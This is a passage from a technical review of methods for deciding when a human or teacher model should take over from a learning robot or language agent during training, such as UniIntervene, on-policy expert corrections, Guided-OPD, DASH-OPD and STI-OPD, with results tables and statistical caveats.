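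*HELP* (2026) divides the work between floor operators, who each look after several robots, reset scenes and call for takeovers, and specially trained teleoperators, who provide the corrections. The teleoperators are the most expensive workers and no longer have to watch the robots, but the floor operators still do. Human gating is also still used to train very large fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, uses HG-DAgger to prepare the starting policy before the robots learn from their own runs.

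### Letting software provide most of the help

A team can also stay within its budget by having software handle most of the robot's problems. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how close the robot is to success and to detect when that estimate stops rising. ThriftyDAgger's risk measure would flag any state with a low chance of success. UniIntervene uses the trend instead because a robot often passes through difficult states while making good progress, such as when it adjusts its grip.

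When progress stalls, the system searches its records of past interventions for a similar problem and steers the arm towards the good state that followed. A person steps in only if this isn't enough. On five real tasks, people controlled the arm for 14.6 per cent of the training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning system in which a person makes all the corrections. Average success rose from 81 to 88 per cent.

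UniIntervene's modules stay fixed while the robot improves, so they may keep interrupting a robot that no longer needs them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, therefore train a scheduler alongside the robot. It repeatedly chooses between three controllers:

- the robot's own policy;
- a correction that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration;
- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements and gripper actions for the task, based on where the objects are.

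The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for time and for using either kind of assistance. If it relied too heavily on assistance, it would have no evidence that the robot had improved. The system therefore makes the robot work unassisted at regular intervals, and lengthens these periods when the robot does well. On a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training, while its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

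The results for five real tasks were:

| Method | Success, % | Steps under human control, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 83.67 | 54.03 |
| AutoSERL | 73.67 | 14.29 |
| UniIntervene | 83.67 | 18.84 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67 | 0.77 |

AutoSERL gets its automatic corrections from a single demonstration. The longest training session with UniIntervene++ took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of it.

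Most of the saving comes from replacing the person, since some form of assistance was still active in 56 per cent of training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. When they kept all three controllers but chose among them at random with fixed odds, success was 75 and 80 per cent, compared with 88 and 85 per cent for the learned scheduler. Better timing therefore helped, but far less than having a program that could already do much of the task. The 0.77 per cent figure excludes any work needed to prepare that program.

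It also doesn't count the time someone spends standing by. Human takeover remains a safety override that the scheduler doesn't control and its reward doesn't penalize. A supervisor therefore can't set a budget for UniIntervene++ as they can for ThriftyDAgger.

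## At which turn should an expert take over from a language agent during training?

Roboticists built most of their gates for actions that are lists of numbers, such as steering angles, so the gates can measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. A language agent's action is a paragraph of reasoning and a tool call, and its state is the whole text of the run so far. Two search commands can look different and find the same lines, and two file paths that differ by one letter can lead to different files. A limit on the distance between two actions is therefore a poor way to decide when an expert should take over from a language agent.

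In other ways language agents are easier to correct. A coding agent can wait hours for advice, while a car can't stop in mid-swerve, and researchers can often copy the agent's environment or return it to an earlier state. To go back, they have to restore the agent's files and running programs as well as delete the last few turns from its history. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, built a sandbox (an isolated computer for the agent to work in) that saves and restores files and programs together. Restoring a state takes about 2 milliseconds on average. Two earlier systems took about half a second, which is already fast enough for a person who needs minutes to read a transcript, but the extra speed matters when researchers want to try many continuations from the same turn. As *ACRFence* (2026) points out, restoring a saved state does not undo effects outside the sandbox, such as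 an email the agent has sent.

Replay also lets researchers test how a single teacher action changes the outcome, which is very hard to do with a robot. *UOPD* (2026) replays a learner's saved actions up to a chosen turn, inserts one action by a teacher model, and then lets the learner continue. Apart from randomness in the learner's later choices, any difference in the outcome comes from that one action. In coding, the project's own tests can often score the outcome without a person.

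The simplest way to choose the turn is to fix a schedule or draw it at random, without measuring anything about the run. All the evidence on such schemes comes from experiments that used models as experts, and nearly all the learners were small, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Several experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs that is no longer a reliable test. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark reports OpenAI's finding that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Scores also depend on the set-up, so only differences within one paper are worth much. When Lauffer and colleagues tested an earlier 32-billion-parameter model themselves, it solved 36.4 per cent of the bugs, compared with the 40.2 per cent its developers had reported.

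### Handing over at a random turn

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections. It produced the yamllint run in which Claude took over after 29 turns, and it works like this:

1. The system draws a turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. The learner works on the bug until that turn.
3. The system rewrites the history in the teacher model's usual format, including the earlier tool calls. Nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote them.
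4. The teacher works on the bug until the run ends.
5. The researchers run the tests and discard every run that fails. They also discard runs that the learner finished before the handover.
6. The learner trains on the teacher's turns.

In DAgger, the expert labels each state but doesn't have to act on the label, so we don't learn whether it would have led to a fix. Here the teacher finishes the task, so tests can check the result. But the method loses DAgger's guarantee, and the teacher doesn't label the learner's individual mistakes before the handover, only showing how to recover from their combined effect.

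The random turn is meant to cover as many of the learner's situations as possible. To see how those situations differ from the teacher's, Lauffer and colleagues let two cloned learners and the teacher each attempt ten problems 50 times. They used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a normal distribution to small groups of these lists. The Fréchet distance between a learner's distribution and the teacher's is

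d² = ‖μ_L − μ_T‖² + tr(Σ_L + Σ_T − 2(Σ_L Σ_T)^½),

where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Each group had only ten histories, far too few to estimate 4,096 dimensions well, but the distance between random groups of the teacher's own runs stayed very low. The drift is therefore probably real. It doesn't show how much of the drift consists of mistakes, because a learner that takes a different but equally good route also moves away from the teacher.

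The results for the 32-billion-parameter learner, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, were:

| Training data | Bugs solved, % |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the learner's initial training | 31.2 |
| 2,000 demonstrations | 34.4 |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0 |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0 |
| As above, without the loop filter | 36.4 |
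| As above, without masking | 31.8 |

A half-and-half mixture of 1,922 runs beat 2,000 demonstrations by 4.6 percentage points, or 23 bugs. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 3 points. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because both models faced the same bugs, but this doesn't account for random variation between training runs. The result is encouraging but could be chance. Two other results make it a little more convincing: the mixture also beat 3,000 demonstrations, and corrected runs also did better than demonstrations with a 7-billion-parameter learner. Corrected runs also contain fewer teacher turns to learn from, since the learner performs the first part.

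In early tests, mixing corrected runs with demonstrations worked better than using either alone. This fits Li and Zhang's result that demonstrations are better for teaching the normal course of a task, while corrections are better for teaching recovery.

A person could finish runs in the same way. At the earlier illustrative rates of 0.2 minutes to read a turn and 1 minute to choose an action, someone who takes over after turn 15 of a 40-turn run spends 8 minutes reading and 25 minutes choosing actions. That is 33 minutes for 25 labels, or 1.3 minutes per label, only slightly more than the 1.2 minutes per label for a demonstration. But most of those labels come after the recovery, when the person is simply fixing the bug.

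### Hiding the learner's own turns

A corrected run contains the learner's turns as well as the teacher's. Masking leaves the learner's turns in the history but removes them from the training loss:

loss = − sum over turns of m_t × log π(a_t | h_t),

where h_t is the history before turn t and a_t is the action taken. The mask m_t is 1 if the teacher wrote the action and 0 if the learner did. The learner can therefore read its 29 turns of searching and learn what to do next, without learning to search for 29 turns.

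Removing the mask cut the larger learner's score from 40.0 to 31.8 per cent, almost exactly its starting score. This difference of 41 bugs is much harder to attribute to chance than the others in the table. Training only on the larger learner's own successful runs also made it much worse. Masking made no difference with the smaller learner. The harm from imitating oneself evidently varies between models, but masking has no downside, so there is little reason to leave it out.

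A run can pass the tests and still not be worth copying. Some agents read a file in small pieces for dozens of turns and still fix an easy bug. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. In the experiments with the larger learner, only 45 runs, or 3.6 per cent, failed this check, but leaving them in lowered the learner's score by 3.6 points. Leaving such runs in also lowered the smaller learner's score on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of bugs, from 17 to 11 per cent, below its 13.3 per cent before this training. A long loop supplies many nearly identical examples, so a few bad runs can have a large effect.

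### Early or late handovers

Lauffer and colleagues tested whether the timing of the handover matters by grouping their corrected runs by the turn at which the expert took over. For each of the three groups, they trained the larger learner on 372 runs from that group plus 372 demonstrations. The learner scored 31.0 per cent with handovers in turns 0–6, 32.4 per cent with handovers in turns 7–15 and 32.6 per cent with handovers in turns 16–30.

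They conclude that later handovers help more, but the gap between the first group and the last is eight bugs out of 500, well within sampling error. The learner had already scored 31.2 per cent before this training, so none of the three sets improved it much, and the test was unlikely to show which timing was best. The groups also differ in more than timing. A run can only reach the last group if the learner is still working at turn 16, so the bugs in that group are probably harder than average, and a late handover leaves fewer teacher turns to train on.

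The experiment therefore doesn't favour any particular turn. Taking over earlier does save the expert time, since at the rates above, reading up to turn 5 takes one minute and reading up to turn 25 takes five.

### Alternating turn by turn

Li and colleagues, studying DAgger for coding agents, compare two ways of dividing a run between learner and teacher. In the first, DAgger's weighted coin toss decides who takes each turn. In the second, the learner acts for up to 40 turns and the teacher finishes, with longer learner stretches becoming more common as training goes on. In both, the learner trains on the teacher's labels for all turns, as in DAgger. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified bugs solved.

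| Training | 4 billion parameters, % | 8 billion parameters, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Learner first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Alternating turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

With the two learners, alternating beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, and the single handover by 2.8 and 2.5. These differences are small compared with a standard error of nearly 3 points. But alternating scored higher in all four comparisons, so it is probably at least as good as a single handover.

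DAgger needs only the text of the teacher's action, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which people can't supply and many companies don't reveal for their models.

This comparison tests coverage. Because the teacher labels every turn in both methods, it doesn't show which turns to label when there is time for only a few. Li and colleagues also had the teacher take most of the turns. Its share fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 60 per cent in the third and stayed there, whereas in the original DAgger it must shrink towards zero. With a 40 per cent share, the learner takes all of any given five consecutive turns only about 1 per cent of the time, so a long fruitless search like the yamllint run would almost never occur in the alternating data, although it could in the runs with a single handover.

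Yet the alternating learners stayed close to the teacher when they later acted alone. Li and colleagues measured how far the smaller learner's token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the states the learner reached by itself. With cloning, this gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then slowly rose to about 0.126, while with either way of sharing runs it stayed near 0.10. Short interruptions may be enough to teach the learner to recover from early mistakes before they lead to a long series of wrong steps.

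### Letting the teacher fade out

Whether the teacher should keep acting to the end of training is less clear. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, tested this on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, all simulated in text. Their method, Guided-OPD, lets the teacher take each turn with probability

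β = (1 + cos(πx)) / 2,

where x runs from 0 to 1 over the first 80 per cent of training. After that, the learner takes every turn. With a learner of 1.7 billion parameters, average success was 19.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent when the teacher never acted.

Giving the teacher a fixed share of turns throughout did not help. Success was 16.1 per cent when the teacher took 25 per cent of turns, 15.6 per cent when it took 50 and 14.8 per cent when it took 75. The score that gives credit for partly finished tasks rose with the teacher's share, so these learners seem to have picked up the steps of a good run without learning to complete one alone.

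However, the shape of the curve made a surprisingly large difference. A straight-line decline led to 17.0 per cent success and an exponential one to 15.8. If a small change in the schedule can remove most of the benefit, that benefit may be specific to these tasks or partly due to chance. The coding study did not test reducing the teacher's share to zero, so its 60 per cent may have been too high.

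Teacher turns were introduced because the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the learner's text as runs went on. Li, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable. But a teacher may assign low probability to a bad action because it can produce a better one. A more direct test is to let the teacher write the next turn and see whether it helps.

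### Labelling after the run is over

The teacher doesn't have to act in the environment. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher waits until the learner has finished its run, then writes one alternative turn for every state the learner visited. This is DAgger with the teacher's share of actions set to zero. None of the alternatives is carried out or appears in a later history, so the teacher can write them all at once without waiting for the environment.

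The training loss averages over the tokens in each alternative and then over all the alternatives, so a turn with a long explanation counts no more than a turn with a short one. This would be useful with human experts, because some write much more than others.

Sun and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter learner. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned the game through reinforcement learning.

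| Method | Familiar rooms, % | New rooms, % | Hard tasks, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 32.1 | 25.4 | 5.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 65.7 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Step-level distillation | 84.3 | 82.1 | 10.7 |
| Teacher | 85.7 | 76.9 | 6.6 |

The gain over on-policy distillation is large on the first two sets and absent on the third. Sun and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper that used the same models, so some of the difference could come from the set-up. The comparison also omits on-policy expert corrections, so it doesn't show whether an agent learns as much from the teacher's alternatives as from a real takeover.

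Unexecuted labels can repeat the same correction without showing what to do next. In the coding example, if the learner opens linter.py at turn 3 and never leaves it, the expert's labels for turns 4, 5 and 6 may all be "open config.py". In a takeover, the expert opens config.py and shows the steps that follow. With DAgger, the learner would have to learn to open config.py and do so in a later round before the expert could label the next step.

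If the expert is a person, labelling finished runs has the advantage that no run has to pause for an answer. The expert can read ten transcripts in an afternoon and skip the turns that were fine.

### The learner's history and the expert's words

An agent's situation consists of the earlier turns and the part of the current turn already written. The learner writes both in on-policy distillation, while in step-level distillation it writes the earlier turns and the teacher writes the whole current turn. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) varied the two parts separately.

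Their teacher was a frozen copy of the learner with extra written guidance about the task. In every version, the learner trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The tasks were answering questions with tools, office work, ALFWorld and online shopping. For the learner with 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family, success rates were:

| History by | Current turn by | Questions, % | Office, % | ALFWorld, % | Shopping, % |
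| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | Teacher | 84.9 | 75.2 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| Learner | Teacher | 85.2 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Teacher | Learner | 84.3 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Learner | Learner | 79.1 | 70.9 | 67.8 | 67.9 |

Across three models and four tasks, training on the learner's history followed by a turn the teacher wrote did best in 10 of 12 cases, while using the learner's own turn after the same kind of history did worst in all 12. This helps explain why DAgger and step-level distillation beat on-policy distillation. Training on situations the learner reaches is useful, but the teacher should write a new turn rather than give feedback on the learner's.

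Gao and colleagues checked this by asking the teacher to finish turns the learner had begun. When the teacher began a new turn after an earlier mistake, 80 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter model's actions were appropriate, compared with 56 per cent when the teacher had to continue from the learner's reasoning and half of its tool call. An expert should therefore take over between turns.

More than 80 per cent of the learner's histories contained an unresolved mistake, compared with under 20 per cent of the teacher's, so the teacher had far more to correct in them. Yet the average gain from using them instead of the teacher's was only about 2 percentage points. Since a correction can take a person four times as much effort as a demonstrated action, such a small gain might not be worth it.

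Average success understates what the corrections taught. Gao and colleagues started four trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model from the same histories, each of which already contained a mistake. The version trained on the learner's histories and the teacher's words was best at correcting the mistake and completing the task. The version trained entirely on the teacher's runs did well on fresh tasks but recovered from mistakes about as poorly as the worst version. Corrections are likely to be most valuable for long tasks, where the learner will almost certainly make a mistake.

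The best mix of examples also changed during training. Using more demonstrations, which the teacher writes in full, in the first half of training raised success by 9 to 13 points at the halfway mark, but by at most 2 points at the end. Early demonstrations seem to speed up learning but have little effect on final success.

### Experts who know too much

The teacher in Gao and colleagues' work had the same abilities as its learner and was useful only because it had more information. People who correct a coding agent often have more information too. For example, a maintainer may remember that yamllint reads its ignore list in config.py, while the agent has only the bug report.

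Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, show how this can go wrong. In their method, LEAP, the learner attempts a task, and if it fails, a teacher model corrects the run turn by turn. The teacher sees information that the learner will never have, such as the location of every object in ALFWorld. The best learner after several rounds is guaranteed an average performance per turn of at least

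J(teacher) − H × (ε + γ).

J(teacher) is the teacher's own average performance, H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and γ is the remaining training error. The important term is ε, the gap between what the teacher does using information the learner can't see and the closest the learner could get to that behavior using only the history. A better-informed teacher raises J(teacher) but can also raise ε.

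In the main ALFWorld test, GPT-4o was the teacher and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was the learner. The learner solved 65.7 per cent of new tasks after cloning and 91.8 per cent after three rounds of corrections. Without the secret information, GPT-4o also solved 65.7 per cent.

Choudhury and Sodhi then wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each allowing it to use more of what it knew. After one round, the success rate was 73.1 per cent with the most restricted teacher, 91.0 per cent with the middle one and 5.2 per cent with the least restricted. When the task was to find two kettles, the least restricted teacher told the learner to go straight to stoveburner 4 because a kettle was there. The middle teacher also chose stoveburner 4, but explained that kettles are more likely to be on stoveburners or countertops than in drawers, a reason the learner could have thought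 of.

An expert might correct the agent with "Open config.py." If a search result in the history mentions config.py, the agent can learn to follow it up. If the expert is relying on memory, the agent learns to guess a file name, and it will guess wrong on the next project. A more useful correction would then be the search that leads to config.py, with the reason for running it, though this may well take the expert longer than naming the file.

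In ALFWorld, the secret information mattered more than the strength of the teacher. The Llama model also reached 91.8 per cent when it used the same information to correct its own runs. In the shopping task, self-correction helped but did not bring the model up to GPT-4o's level. So a team with good task information may not need an outside expert for every correction.

### Where to stop

Lauffer and colleagues hide everything before the handover and train on everything after it. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite with mathematical reasoning. Their model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement step. They train on different parts of the corrected solution and measure performance on 235 problems.

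| What the model trains on | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps before the mistake and the correction | 202 | 7.7 |
| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.1 |
| The correction alone | 162 | 2.9 |
| Everything, including the steps after the correction | 111 | 2.3 |

In *InT*, the correction replaces the first mistake, so the steps before it are correct. In Lauffer and colleagues' runs, the expert takes over at a random turn, so the learner's earlier turns may be full of mistakes. If someone has located the first mistake, the turns before it are probably safe to train on. Otherwise, masking all the turns before the expert takes over is safer.

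The result for the later steps is harder to apply to coding agents. Yang and colleagues were preparing the model for reinforcement learning, where it helps to keep trying different solutions, and the model wrote its own continuations. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, a much stronger model wrote the continuations, which showed how to complete the task. The maths problems also involve no replies from an environment.

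Even so, a short correction could save people a lot of time. At the same rates as before, reading 15 turns and writing one takes 4 minutes, while finishing the run takes 33. The learner can then continue alone from the corrected turn, as in the replays described in *UOPD*, and the tests can be used to check whether it succeeds.

Yang and colleagues filtered their corrections in much this way, with 32 continuations for each. Only 1,076 of 4,048 problems had a correction that led to at least one right answer. Discarding nearly three-quarters of the corrections is acceptable when a model writes them, but it would waste most of a person's work. It may also be unnecessary. In their table, keeping the unsuccessful corrections lowered the number of problems solved only from 202 to 196, although average accuracy fell by about a third. A weak learner can also fail after a good correction, and this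 is most likely on the hard tasks where it needs the most help.

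## Do triggered takeovers beat fixed schedules for language agents?

A fixed schedule gives the teacher model as many turns in a run that is going well as in one that has gone wrong. A triggered takeover depends on a measurement of the run, as in the learner-gated schemes for robots. Language agents need different measurements because their actions are text, but most of the robot signals have a rough counterpart.

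| Signal in robotics | Counterpart for a language agent | Needs the expert at every turn? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the learner's action and the expert's | Ratio of the probabilities that the two give to the same text | Yes |
| Variance across an ensemble | Disagreement among several actions sampled from the learner, or the spread of its next-token probabilities | No |
| Distance from familiar data | Distance between the learner's internal activations in this run and in a successful one | No |
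| Stalled progress | Repeated actions, or repeated replies from the environment | No |

The best-tested gates for language agents use the probability ratio. The main alternatives are two fixed curricula. Guided-OPD, which Li, Zheng and colleagues adapted from DAgger's coin toss, gradually lowers the teacher's chance of taking each turn to zero during training. *TCOD* (2026) instead changes how many turns the learner takes. In one version, the learner acts alone for only the first few turns, and this limit grows during training. In the other, each run starts with expert actions, and their number shrinks until the learner takes every turn.

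### Drift and recovery

Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DASH-OPD*, let disagreement build up over several turns before they call the teacher. After each learner turn, the teacher scores the text of the action, ignoring the reasoning before it:

d = average over the action's tokens of (log p_learner − log p_teacher).

Suppose the command that opens linter.py has ten tokens. The learner and the teacher agree on nine of them, but the learner gives the file name a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03. The ratio is 20 and its logarithm is 3.0, which divided by the ten tokens gives d = 0.30. On the teacher's turns the roles swap, and d measures how unlikely the learner was to write the teacher's action.

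The gate then works as follows:

1. It compares d with the earlier values for the same model in the same run, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. On a learner turn, the drift evidence D becomes max(D + z, 0). If D passes a threshold, the teacher takes the next turn and D returns to zero.
3. On a teacher turn, the recovery evidence R becomes max(R − z, 0). The learner takes over again once R passes a lower threshold and the teacher has acted for at least two turns.
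4. The teacher also steps in if the learner repeats an action, or gets the same reply, three turns in a row.

The teacher takes over when D passes a tenth of the maximum number of turns, and the learner resumes when R passes a thirtieth, so the thresholds are 3 and 1 in a 30-turn task. If z is 0, 0.8, −0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 on the learner's first five turns, D is 0, 0.8, 0.3, 1.5 and then 3.4, and the teacher takes turn 6. If z is then 0 and −1.2 on the teacher's turns, R reaches 1.2 and the learner resumes at turn 8. Waiting for evidence to build up serves the same purpose as hysteresis in LazyDAgger.

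Because z is measured relative to the run's own average, a learner that starts in the wrong file and stays equally wrong produces little evidence of drift. The repetition rule may not help either. In the yamllint run, the learner paged through files, so its actions and the replies kept changing.

### Fourteen comparisons from six training runs

Xia and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train learners with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop. They compared the two curricula with TurnOPD, which adjusts the length of learner-only runs, and AdaSwitch, which hands over to the teacher in the middle of a turn. The table gives success rates in per cent.

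| Training | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 1.7B | ScienceWorld, 4B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy distillation | 26.28 | 36.50 | 7.65 | 16.36 | 10 | 12 |
| TCOD, average of both versions | 28.83 | 36.31 | 5.93 | 19.69 | 11 | 14.5 |
| Guided-OPD | 28.47 | 33.58 | 10.24 | 19.65 | 10 | 13 |
| TurnOPD | 29.20 | 37.59 | 9.33 | 17.20 | 12 | 14 |
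| AdaSwitch | 26.64 | 36.50 | 11.01 | 20.34 | 12 | 14 |
| DASH-OPD | 32.85 | 41.24 | 12.77 | 22.40 | 13 | 16 |

DASH-OPD led in all 14 comparisons, counting partial-credit scores and the two halves of ALFWorld separately. But the 14 come from only six DASH-OPD training runs, all with the same random seed, and each trained learner attempted each task once. On ALFWorld, the gap between 32.85 and 29.20 per cent is 10 tasks out of 274 (90 against 80). If the two results were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4 percentage points. With the smaller learner, DASH-OPD's lead on WebShop is one task out of 100.

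The new method has the highest success rate in all six columns, which is more convincing than any one gap. If all six methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 47,000, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Tuning could still have favoured the new method.

The rival methods did better in their own papers than in the rerun. Li, Zheng and colleagues report ALFWorld results for Guided-OPD that come to 86 of 274 tasks with the smaller learner, compared with 78 in the rerun. That would cut DASH-OPD's lead over it from 12 tasks to 4, although the lead with the larger learner would still be 14. *TCOD* also reports much larger gains for its curricula than the rerun does, though with different models. Its 3-billion-parameter learner's success rate in familiar rooms rose from 65.7 per cent with on-policy distillation to 77.9 and 81.4 per cent with the two versions of the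 curriculum.

Some of DASH-OPD's gain over Guided-OPD could come from more teaching, since the comparison doesn't hold the amount of teaching equal. DASH-OPD needed about half as many switches as Guided-OPD on ScienceWorld and about 70 per cent fewer on ALFWorld, which would matter to a person who has to catch up at every handover. However, its takeovers were longer. In a sample of training runs, the learner typically held control for four or five turns before a switch and the teacher for about four, so the teacher may have written 40 to 50 per cent of the turns, compared with an average of 40 per cent under Guided-OPD's schedule.

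Accumulating disagreement across turns before switching seems to be essential. When Xia and colleagues let disagreement on a single turn trigger a switch, with thresholds lowered to match, success on ALFWorld fell to 28.8 and 35.0 per cent, no better than TCOD. When the teacher kept control until the end of the run after taking over, success was 27.7 and 36.1 per cent. Removing the repetition rule made no difference to the smaller learner and lowered the larger one's success by about 2 points.

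### A takeover decided by a weighted coin toss

Disagreement on a single turn is a noisy measurement, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, handle the noise in a different way. Their method, STI-OPD, makes each takeover a matter of chance:

1. The learner writes a complete turn, but the environment does not execute it yet.
2. The teacher scores every token. With r as the teacher's probability divided by the learner's, each token's disagreement is r − 1 − log r.
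3. The average over the turn is s.
4. With probability s/(1 + s), the teacher writes a new turn in place of the learner's. Otherwise the learner's turn goes ahead.
5. The learner proposes the next turn in either case.

A token's disagreement is zero when the teacher and the learner give it the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the teacher's probability is a tenth of the learner's, the disagreement is 1.4. The teacher's chance of stepping in rises with the average disagreement, from 20 per cent at an average of 0.25 to 50 per cent at an average of 1, so no one has to choose a threshold.

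STI-OPD can stop a bad action before it happens, while DASH-OPD lets it happen and takes over on the next turn. Under STI-OPD, the coding agent would never open linter.py, which saves a turn but leaves the learner with no example of how to recover. Whether the takeover comes before or after the action matters more when the action can't be undone.

The learner then has to train on a mixture of its own text and the teacher's. On-policy distillation estimates how far the teacher disagrees with what the learner would write, and teacher-written tokens are the wrong sample for that estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each of these tokens by an importance weight,

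w = p_learner / p_teacher.

If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the learner gave it 0.2, the weight is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average for a given history, but it doesn't undo the teacher's influence on which histories occur. It also gives the least weight to text the learner would almost never have written, even when that text is the correction the learner needs.

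### Is it the timing or the training?

In the main tests, the teacher had 4 billion parameters and the learners had 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion. STI-OPD produced the best results among the trained learners in every test, and the larger learner scored 27.5 per cent on ScienceWorld, above its teacher's 26.1 per cent. The comparison did not include DASH-OPD.

In the most useful test for choosing between triggers and schedules, four methods each received the same number of teacher interventions. The ALFWorld column below shows the 1.7-billion-parameter learner's unweighted average across six task categories.

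| Method | When the teacher steps in | ALFWorld, % | ScienceWorld, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STI-OPD | By chance, more often when disagreement is high | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| FutureBridge-OPD | At high disagreement, checked against how the learner continues | 58.7 | 18.7 |
| Guided-OPD | On a fixed schedule | 50.7 | 13.1 |
| Relay-OPD | Where the teacher's and the learner's continuations differ in tendency | 46.3 | 14.6 |

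Two triggered methods clearly beat the schedule. Relay-OPD, which also uses a trigger, was slightly better than the schedule on ScienceWorld but worse in all six ALFWorld categories. A poor trigger can therefore do worse than intervening with a fixed probability. The test equalises the number of interventions but not their length, and some of these methods let the teacher write more than one turn at a time.

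These methods also differ in how the learner trains on the teacher's text. Further tests, without the equal budget, help to separate this from timing:

| Method | ALFWorld, % | ScienceWorld, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STI-OPD | 66.0 | 27.5 |
| With forward KL instead of the weighted loss | 63.3 | 23.1 |
| With a takeover whenever s exceeds 1 | 61.7 | 23.2 |
| Without importance weights | 59.0 | 21.5 |
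| TCOD | 58.9 | 18.7 |
| Guided-OPD | 54.0 | 16.2 |

Without the weights, STI-OPD matches TCOD on ALFWorld, so the training loss accounts for much of its lead. Forward KL on teacher-written text amounts to ordinary cloning, which is also how Guided-OPD trains on its teacher turns. The forward-KL version of STI-OPD still beats Guided-OPD by 9 and 7 points, and better timing probably explains a good part of that gap.

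The spread between training runs is at most 0.6 points in these tests. That is surprisingly small, since ALFWorld's full test set averages about 46 tasks per category, which makes one task worth about 2 points of a category's score.

Liu and colleagues found that a threshold on a single turn's disagreement did worse than the coin toss at all three settings they tried. Xia and colleagues had found the same weakness and solved it by accumulating evidence. Both the coin toss and accumulating evidence seem better than reacting to every turn that crosses the threshold.

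Training with forward KL also lowered the larger learner's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 71.3 to 65.7, while the weighted loss raised it to 74.3. Human corrections come without probabilities, so a team can't calculate importance weights for them and would normally have to use behavior cloning. The team should check whether the agent is losing other abilities as it learns.

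### High disagreement on a correct action

All these triggers rely on disagreement to identify the turns where help is useful, but the connection can be loose. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the learner had to cool an apple and put it in a microwave. It cooled the apple correctly, with s at 0.99. It then tried five times to use the microwave without walking over to it, and failed each time with s between 0.48 and 0.84. The correct action had the highest disagreement of the six, and a threshold of 1 would have missed all five failures.

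*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) tests this more systematically. For a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, the researchers found the token where the learner and a larger teacher disagreed most, replaced it with the teacher's choice and compared the final answers. The change made a wrong answer right in 9.6 per cent of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.8. This shows that the learner can be on track to a correct answer even at the point where it disagrees most with the teacher. Replacing one token is a much smaller intervention than taking over a whole turn, so takeovers could still help.

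Too much help can also hurt. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a teacher intervened while a small model learned mathematics from short solutions. The model's best accuracy during training was 67.0 per cent without intervention, 68.5 with an intervention level of 15.6 per cent, and 64.5 at double that level. However, the highest level kept accuracy from falling as far later in training. In a related test on partly trained models, intervening around the middle of a solution worked better than intervening as early as possible, and the best point differed between sets of problems.

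MAESTRO checks disagreement between the teacher and the learner at the end of each paragraph and lets the teacher write more when disagreement is larger. A 1.7-billion-parameter learner trained this way averaged 47.1 per cent on eight mathematics tests, compared with 45.2 for Relay-OPD and 45.1 with takeovers of fixed length. The teacher's share of the text fell from about 16 to 5 per cent during training without any schedule, because disagreement between the two models shrank. A language agent, unlike a model solving mathematics problems, works in an environment that responds to each step, so the best place to intervene may be different.

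### Consulting the expert to decide whether to consult the expert

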